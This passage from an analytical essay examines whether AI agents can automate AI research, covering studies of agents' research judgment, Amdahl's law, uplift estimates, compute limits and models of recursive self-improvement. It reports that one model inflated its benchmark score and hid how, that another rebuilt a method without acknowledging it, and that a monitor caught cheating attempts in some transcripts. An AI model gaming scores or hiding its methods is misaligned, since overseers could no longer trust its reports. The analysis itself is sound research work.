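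Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably memorised the SDPO paper. Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so part of the difficulty is making an idea work after having it.

This result makes it harder to argue that agents can automate whatever a program can score. Sol and Fable 5 had a clear number to improve and plenty of computing time. Fable 5 had closed 82 percent of the gap in Prime Intellect's test, where known techniques were enough, but made no progress in Epoch AI's, where it had to go beyond them. The standard was high, however, because SDPO is a successful invention and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers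 the same problem and computing time, and no knowledge of SDPO. Epoch AI has tested only one invention so far, but plans to add more.

### Answering an open question

Other researchers have tested whether agents can produce whole papers. An early approach was to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling reviewers which ones they were. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But reviewers often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A paper can also read well even if its experiments are unsound. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open research problems, cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80 percent of coding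 agents' tasks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead used graders who already knew the answers. They took the main questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use and additional processor time. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

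They rejected both papers. The first scored 2 out of 6 and the second scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

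The agents went wrong after that. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that the kind of detector its question called for could not exist, although it had tried only a few. Other AI models repeatedly reviewed both agents' work and identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but never started again. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

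The study has serious limits. It covers only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit something, so they could not stop and report that they had no good result. A software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to design the study, which discloses that members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the AI reviewers also rejected nearly all the drafts, so bias among the human reviewers probably doesn't explain the low scores. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same failures recurred.

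Their results may underestimate the best systems available inside labs. They could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have held Fable 5 back in Epoch AI's test. But newer models still struggle with open-ended research. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine learning challenges. The models had 12 hours for each challenge and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

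In Epoch AI's study, GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its score and hid how it had done so, but in the rerun by Kirgis and colleagues, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that its idea had failed. Two cases can't establish the cause, but an agent trying to raise a score has an obvious reason to cheat that an agent answering an open question lacks. If that explains the difference, the clear scores that make machine learning research easy to automate also make an agent's results harder to trust.

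### Research taste

Both studies suggest that agents are much better at making progress on a given goal than at deciding what is worth pursuing. Researchers call the second ability taste or judgment. It includes choosing a question, deciding which result would settle it, and knowing when to abandon an approach. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people supplied good questions and the agents came up with plausible hypotheses, but the agents fell short in the smaller decisions that followed. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI will progress quickly wherever a program can verify success, for example in making existing systems more efficient, but that this won't lead to broad self-improvement.

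Anthropic measured judgment more directly by testing whether models could choose the next step in real research sessions. The test used 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model that could see how the session ended decided whether the researcher or the tested model had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

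The 64 percent figure covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic found that the models made the better suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. If the two samples are typical of bad and good decisions, a model's suggestions would be better more often than not only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time. Anthropic's researchers surely choose badly less often than that. They could still benefit from asking Claude for a second opinion, but they would make worse decisions if they always followed it. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is the more important result, because it shows that this kind of judgment can improve quickly.

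Prime Intellect found another sign of improvement. The 18 models it tested proposed similar ideas, and the best ones did better mainly because they ran their experiments more carefully. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, or treated crashes caused by their own code as failures of the idea. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Opus 4.8, which dropped its ideas too soon in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, closed 39 percent of the gap, less than half as much as Fable 5. Part of what people call taste may therefore be care with evidence, and newer models have more of it. But Fable 5's failure in Epoch AI's test suggests that care is not enough.

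Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste. They argue that if only the final result matters, a lab could try a wide variety of ideas and keep whichever works. An idea that sounds elegant may also do worse than a crude one. Their argument is plausible for experiments that take less than two hours, but much less plausible for a training run that occupies a large part of a lab's processors for weeks, because someone has to choose which idea to try before the result is known. A wide search also needs ideas that differ from one another, and the agents in Wen and colleagues' project produced those only after people had pointed them in different directions.

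### Whether incremental work is enough

Anthropic responds to doubts about taste by arguing that most progress between breakthroughs is incremental. It cites Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, and argues that the perspiration is becoming automated. Anthropic says that even if Claude never develops good taste, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions and steer far more work than before.

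Some evidence for this comes from production work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol worked from a fairly underspecified prompt. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this, so outsiders know little about how much help Sol had.

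But the argument treats all incremental research as alike. SDPO is an incremental advance, one training technique among many, yet two of the best models available could not find anything comparable. Kirgis and colleagues took their two questions from ordinary conference submissions. Agents therefore fall short on some of the work between breakthroughs as well as on the breakthroughs themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the labs knows how much frontier progress depends on such questions. A lab that gets most of its gains from faster code, cleaner data and larger training runs could go without answering them for some time.

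The claim that people could steer far more work also assumes that they can rely on the agents' results. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result because the models' reports were misleading. Anthropic's August project was more encouraging. A monitoring model read about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 2.4 percent of them, but Anthropic warns that monitoring may work less well on future models.

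Anthropic's last argument is that taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test and Prime Intellect's results both support this view, and models have repeatedly overcome weaknesses that looked fundamental. However, this is a forecast, and the reply about incremental work was not meant to depend on it. For now, agents can do much of the work of reaching a goal that people have set and can check. No test has yet shown that they can keep a research programme going once people stop choosing the goals.

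## What happens when only part of the research work is automated

Agents now do much of the coding and experimenting in AI research, but people still choose most of the questions and interpret the results. The time this human work takes limits how much a project can speed up, however fast the agents become.

Suppose a researcher spends eight weeks of a ten-week project writing code and running experiments, and the other two deciding what to try and what the results mean. If an agent makes the first part ten times faster, the eight weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other two don't change. The project now takes 2.8 weeks, so it is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the agent did its part instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so the total speedup can't exceed a factor of five.

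In general terms, let p be the share of the original time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds it up. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s of its old time, and the total speedup S is one divided by that:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. They use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when they can split only part of it among many processors.

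Once the agents are fast, making them even faster adds little to the total speedup. In the example, an agent that did its share 100 times faster instead of 10 would raise the total speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. The researcher would gain more from an agent that was still 10 times faster but could also take over one of the two remaining weeks of work, which would raise the total to 5.3.

Sceptics of rapid self-improvement often point out that the last 5 percent of a process can determine how fast the whole process runs. This follows from Amdahl's law, but under the same law a researcher who had automated 95 percent of the work could go up to 20 times as fast, which most people would consider a large gain. The law therefore supports their scepticism only if the part that is hard to automate is fairly large.

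### The Baumol effect and weak links

In the ten-week project, deciding what to do took 20 percent of the researcher's time before the researcher had the agent and 71 percent afterwards. The share rose because the rest of the work took less time, not because the researcher became slower at deciding.

Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farms and factories became much more productive, so their share of the economy fell, while services that were hard to speed up took a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

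The effect makes it easy to underestimate how much AI has changed the work inside a lab. Researchers might spend nearly all their time on judgment and meetings because AI has barely touched their work, or because it has taken over almost everything else. At Anthropic, for example, code review became a bottleneck because writing code had become so fast.

Aghion and colleagues built the effect into a model of the economy. Production consists of many tasks, each done by either a machine or a person. Every task is essential, and more of one can't easily make up for less of another, so the scarcest tasks, which economists call weak links, hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) give an extreme case in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where an economy with infinite output of every task but one would still produce only as much as that last task allowed. Charles Jones, who worked on both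 papers, applies the idea to research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Computers provide some evidence for weak links. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in the US private sector fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because prices dropped faster than use grew. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would presumably have devoted a growing share of their spending to it.

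Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts another example from Jones, in which AI makes all software free. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so by Amdahl's law the gain is about 2 percent. This is a good reason to doubt that better coding agents alone will transform the whole economy, but the same arithmetic allows a far larger gain at a frontier lab, where coding takes up far more than 2 percent of the work.

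Weak links also limit AI's benefits more than its harms. An economy gets the full benefit of AI only after nearly every link has improved, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. So even if weak links keep growth slow, as the normal-technology thesis would predict, they don't protect against misuse to the same degree.

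### When researchers can trade thinking for code

Researchers can often replace some thinking with coding, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the two in fixed proportions. When code takes little effort to write, they can test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which one is most promising. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra thinking to match, and the higher the elasticity, the more easily code can replace thinking.

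In a July 2026 note, Kwa used a standard economic formula to work out what this means for AI researchers. Let b be the share of time that a researcher spent coding before AI, g the factor by which AI speeds up each hour of coding, and e the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else. Then researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the useful output of a researcher's time, is

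U = [b·g^(e−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(e−1))

The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.

Amdahl's law is the special case in which e is zero. Both exponents become −1, and the formula reduces to the earlier equation in different notation, U = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g). If researchers spent half their time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster, uplift is 1.78, and no coding speedup could raise it above 2.

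When e is 1, the formula divides by zero, but its result approaches g^b as e approaches 1. With the same numbers, that is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Uplift then has no ceiling and keeps rising as long as coding gets faster. When e is between 0 and 1, there is a ceiling, but it is higher than in Amdahl's law. If e is 0.5, for example, infinitely fast coding would make a researcher four times as productive.

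The elasticity therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it directly for AI research. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for tasks in the economy as a whole, based on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which almost always find values below 1. At 0.3, the ceiling for a researcher who spent half their time coding would be about 2.7. But this figure may not apply to AI research, because replacing workers with machines across an economy differs from one person deciding whether to run another experiment or think for another hour.

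### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa found a way to estimate uplift without knowing the elasticity. The estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. This figure measures output, while the g in the formula is a speed, and the two differ because people change how they spend their time. For example, a researcher who codes 16 times as fast but spends half as long coding produces eight times as much code.

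Writing M for the increase in code output, the relationship is

M = g^e / U^(e−1)

The table shows the coding speed and uplift that different elasticities imply when M is 8 and b is one half. It compares these with the uplift that would follow if the 8 were a speed.

| Elasticity (e) | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if code output is 8 times as high | Coding speedup that this output implies | Share of time then spent coding |
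|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

If we knew only how much AI speeds up coding, uplift could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.7. Knowing how much more code researchers produce narrows the range to between 2.75 and 3.07 for elasticities of 0.5 and above. When code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers shift time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. A lower elasticity therefore implies a larger coding speedup, and their effects on uplift nearly cancel.

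The close cancelling is partly luck. Kwa shows that small changes in the elasticity have no effect on the estimate when output has risen about 7.4 times, which is near Anthropic's figure of 8. If Anthropic's code output reached 20 times the old level, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. Output would then no longer be a precise guide, though it would still be a better one than speed.

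The estimate is much more sensitive to how researchers spent their time before AI. Kwa's figure of one half for the share spent coding is roughly the median of what people said seemed reasonable, and Kwa acknowledges how uncertain it is. At an elasticity of 1, uplift is exactly 2 if coding took up a third of the time, and lower if it took up less. So the conclusion that uplift is above 2 depends on this share, which Anthropic could probably measure but outsiders have to guess.

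Kwa also uses the eightfold increase in code to estimate the elasticity. Under Amdahl's law, researchers who spent half their time coding would never have a reason to produce more than twice as much code, because any more would be useless. An elasticity of 0.3 would fit the increase only if coding were about 114 times as fast and took up only 3.5 percent of researchers' time. Kwa finds this implausible and puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more. If that is right, Amdahl's law is too pessimistic about coding agents. But the estimate assumes that researchers write only as much code as their research can use. The increase could also mean that code is a poor substitute for thinking and that people are writing too much of it.

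Kwa refines the model to allow for AI being less help with important code. The refined model divides code into low-stakes work, such as a quick plotting script, and high-stakes work, such as the code behind a large experiment. If each took up half of coding time, for example, AI might make the low-stakes half 23 times faster and the high-stakes half only 2.8 times faster. For plausible mixes of the two, uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7.

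### Three ways the estimate could be wrong

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth about as much as it used to be, but AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which would mean that real code output had risen to 4.4 times the old level instead of 8, and that uplift was between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI was already writing most of the code when this rise began, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced.

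Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now have agents build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws every dependency between a project's tasks. They also had agents redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The formula discounts extra code, but perhaps not by enough. Kwa estimates that this would bring uplift below 2 only if AI sped up the writing of such code more than 20 times and the code were only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code.

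Researchers may also use their time badly. Directing agents can be more fun than writing code by hand or thinking through a difficult result. Merged code is easy to count, so staff may produce more of it because it looks like progress. This would undermine the method, which treats how researchers spend their time as evidence of what is most useful. Kwa expects the problem to get worse as agents improve.

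Kwa's central estimate after weighing these problems is an uplift of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who commented on a draft. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single measure. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times and Kwa's argument fails. If researchers spend half their time coding and the elasticity is 1, that increase in output would mean an uplift of about 1.6.

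The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. That assumption is probably too strict, since OpenAI's researchers use agents in every phase of their work. If agents made the rest of the job just 1.3 times faster, Kwa's basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. On balance, an uplift of around 2 seems reasonable, but outsiders can't say with any confidence whether the true figure is above or below 2. The lab's overall pace would rise by less, because it also depends on compute.

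### Whether the remaining work keeps shrinking

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of work between people and agents. In the ten-week project, the speedup has a ceiling of 5 only while people keep the same two weeks of work. If agents took over half of the remaining human work every year, the ceiling would rise to 10, then 20, then 40. Most of the disagreement about human bottlenecks is about whether agents will keep taking over this work, and how quickly.

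Aghion and colleagues modeled how automating research would affect the discovery of new ideas, assuming that research tasks can't easily replace one another. If automation advances once and then stops, ideas come faster for a while, but the long-run growth rate returns to what it was because human researchers are still scarce. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is permanently faster but steady. Growth explodes only if machines take over every task and new ideas don't become too hard to find. If tasks can replace one another more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, growth can explode while people still do some of the work, provided machines do enough of it.

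The share of tasks left to humans has been shrinking across the economy for decades. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Most of the gains came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones. This history is evidence against treating the human share of research as fixed, but equally against expecting explosive growth as soon as that share starts to shrink, since seven decades of automation did not produce it.

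In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least fifty years. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060, after the last weak links are automated. The inputs are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic".

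Critics accept much of the model but expect the weak links to be automated sooner. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links.

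These forecasts cover the whole economy, including farms, hospitals and building sites. A lab has far fewer tasks to automate, and nearly all of them are done on a computer. Its weak links could therefore disappear decades before the economy's do. Research in the labs might then speed up greatly while growth in the wider economy stays as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that tasks which are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They base this on a theoretical model in which AI speeds up both software and hardware research, and they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold research back. Their co-authors include Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI.

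Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, took a first step towards filling that gap. They agree that human labour could become a bottleneck if agents can help with only some parts of research, for example because they lack taste. Using the uplift that AI engineers report, they calculated that since coding agents arrived, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has raised research productivity by about 9 percent. In their model, AI progress would begin to accelerate on its own if that figure reached 15 percent. It has been rising, as one would expect if agents were taking over more of the work. In a summary for METR, *Economics of recursive self-improvement*, two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't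 rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's figures for the research that Claude leads suggest that the human share of the work inside labs is shrinking. But the early gains may be the easier ones, since the remaining tasks are those that agents have found hardest. A lab could automate half of the remaining work this year and then need ten years to automate the other half.

Some of what remains may be waiting time, which more skill can't shorten. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. A fixed minimum like this would rule out infinite growth, but it wouldn't make progress gradual. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses an old thought experiment in which AI doubles the speed of computers in two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months,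 and computing speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed never becomes infinite, but it still ends up growing 16-fold every year. Ord adds that if each round also brings a larger improvement than the one before, progress can be faster than exponential even when every round takes the same time.

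## Experiment compute and diminishing returns as limits on self-improvement

Agents can shorten the time a researcher spends on a project, but they don't give the lab more chips. To test an idea, a researcher usually has to train one model with the change and another without it, and a lab can run only as many of these tests as its chips allow. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, and the rest for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, found similar estimates for Chinese labs.

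Agents also need chips to run on, so an automated lab has to divide its chips between the agents that design experiments and the experiments themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Experiment compute matters for the objection because a lab can write its own software but depends on other companies for chips and electricity. If automated research needs ever more of both, the lab's progress will still depend on their factories and power stations.

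### From researcher uplift to overall pace

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a rough way to combine labour and compute, which Kwa used to interpret the estimate of uplift at Anthropic. Let U be researcher uplift and C the factor by which a lab's compute has grown. The R&D speedup, S, is then

S = U^0.55 × C^0.45

Holding compute fixed (C = 1) isolates the effect of AI. Kwa's basic uplift estimate of 2.83 then gives an R&D speedup of about 1.8. A speedup of 2 would need uplift of about 3.5. If uplift is closer to 2, the speedup is about 1.5.

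With these weights, extra chips count for nearly as much as faster researchers. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year, which multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year even if AI gives researchers no further help. A lab with eight times as much compute and an uplift of 3.5 would have 5.1 times the research effort. Kwa describes this as progress 5.1 times as fast, but that would be true only if new ideas had not become harder to find by then.

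Greenblatt's formula also sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1. The table shows what happens at other elasticities, with the same weights and a fixed amount of compute.

| Researcher uplift | R&D speedup if elasticity is 0.5 | R&D speedup if elasticity is 1 | R&D speedup if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35.4 |
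| Unlimited | 2.2 | no limit | no limit |

At present levels of uplift the elasticity hardly matters, so a lab that measured its own speedup would struggle to tell which of the three columns described it. But if agents multiplied research labour by 100, the lab might work about twice as fast as before or 35 times as fast, depending on the elasticity. Measurements of today's speedups therefore can't show how much faster automation could make research.

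### Whether labour can replace compute

Researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully, or by running small tests before large ones. This works less well if every promising idea eventually needs a large test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the past decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one lab in one year.

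The method uses the change in prices over the decade, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a lab needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, compute's share of its budget falls along with the price. If compute can easily replace labour, the lab buys so much more compute that the share rises. The share rose, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

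They then repeated the analysis, measuring compute by how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than by raw processing power. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they could not do without them. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

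Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second analysis, this implies that every lab could run the same number of large experiments every year, so the quantity they wanted to study never varied. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The first analysis has better data, but its result depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When they calculated it another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements.

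Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second analysis. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but doing so reversed it. This is only weak evidence because there are so few observations.

### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The two analyses differ over how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a lab's largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. If experiments at the old size still show what will work, the lab can keep running them and can afford more as chips get cheaper. If only experiments near the new size are informative, the lab needs 100 times the compute to learn what it learned before. In that case, labs bought more compute over the decade because their models had grown, not because compute was replacing researchers. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help,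 because they increase the effective compute for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

There is good evidence that small experiments can be useful. AI researchers have long used scaling laws, formulas fitted to a series of small models, to predict how a larger one will perform. AI agents have also found training methods that still worked on models several times larger. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't remove the compute limit. A lab that can learn from runs one thousandth the size of its largest can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but it gains this advantage only once. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

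Some of the most valuable ideas are also hard to recognise at small scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains with a lot of compute but relatively small gains with little. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining (the long first stage of training) by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones.

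If progress depends on scale in this way, compute could limit a lab even after its agents had found the right ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the amount of training compute limits how much a better algorithm can help. A lab that stopped adding chips would then eventually stop improving, however good its algorithms were. The real relationship is probably less strict, but past progress may still be a poor guide, because labs made their discoveries while compute was growing very quickly, and nobody knows how many of those discoveries would have been useful without that growth.

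Labs could learn much more about how labour and compute contribute to research progress by testing this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though they admit it would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

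### When ideas get harder to find

Even with plenty of compute, progress may slow because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In fields such as agriculture and computer chips, maintaining a steady rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. An automated lab could offset this by using more efficient software to run more agents on the same chips. Progress would speed up only if the number of agents grew faster than improvements became harder to find.

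Chan and colleagues use a simple growth model to compare the two effects. Let A be capability, which researchers usually measure by efficiency, so that A doubles when a lab can reach the same performance with half the compute. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

rate of change of A = A^(1 − β) × L^λ

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same workforce raises capability by the same percentage every year, and if it is higher, that percentage falls as capability rises. The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

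Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of agents. The percentage growth rate of capability is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ is larger than β by 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the second takes 5.2 months and the tenth 1.7. The lab completes ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, in just under three years. If β is larger by 0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the second takes 6.9 months, the tenth takes 21, and all ten take about ten years. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes six months and ten take five years.

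Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which must be above 1. If r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop. The slower lab in the example still improves a thousandfold in a decade. The two paths are hard to tell apart early on, because after two doublings the accelerating lab is less than two months ahead.

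### Estimates of the threshold

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's work on three subfields of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. Better software has recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Using the average values of λ and β, Chan and colleagues calculated that if AI had fully automated research, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

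Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared the pace of software progress with growth in the number of researchers and found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

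These results are much less certain than the central values suggest. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent ranges extend below the threshold, and one of them runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the authors listed on published papers, so their estimates depend on which authors they included.

The average value of λ, 1.40, is also suspicious. It would mean that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally assume that λ is no higher than 1, because people working at the same time get in one another's way. A likely explanation is that compute was growing along with the number of researchers, and some of the progress it produced was attributed to them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make r too high. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, progress would still become ten times as fast, but reaching that speed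 would take 23 months instead of 17.

A larger problem arises if r includes the contribution of compute, because compute doesn't grow in a purely software-driven explosion. Whitfill and Wu derived the condition for an explosion when compute is fixed. If labour replaces compute easily, with an elasticity above 1, r still only has to exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's contribution to research effort keeps growing. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, r must then exceed about 1.8, and only the highest of the three central estimates does. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, and progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as capability rises. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

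Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to doubt that r is well above the threshold. They count compute as part of research effort and assume that effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year. This puts the return on effort at about 1, so in the simple growth model a lab with fixed compute would fall short of the threshold.

The true value could also be higher than the estimates. Most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning and tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If better researchers can do things that no number of weaker ones could, gains in capability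 add more to a lab's workforce than the standard model allows. But this matters only if agents become better researchers, and so far they have struggled most with the parts of research that need judgment.

These estimates make an explosion from software alone plausible, but they don't make it likely. Chan and colleagues are somewhat more confident. They call the compute evidence mixed, but conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion that fits what researchers know so far.

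### How long each round takes

The simple growth model also makes an impossible prediction. In the example where each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, capability becomes infinite in just under four years. Ord explains that this happens because the model treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. If each round of building has a minimum length, growth stays finite however much each round achieves.

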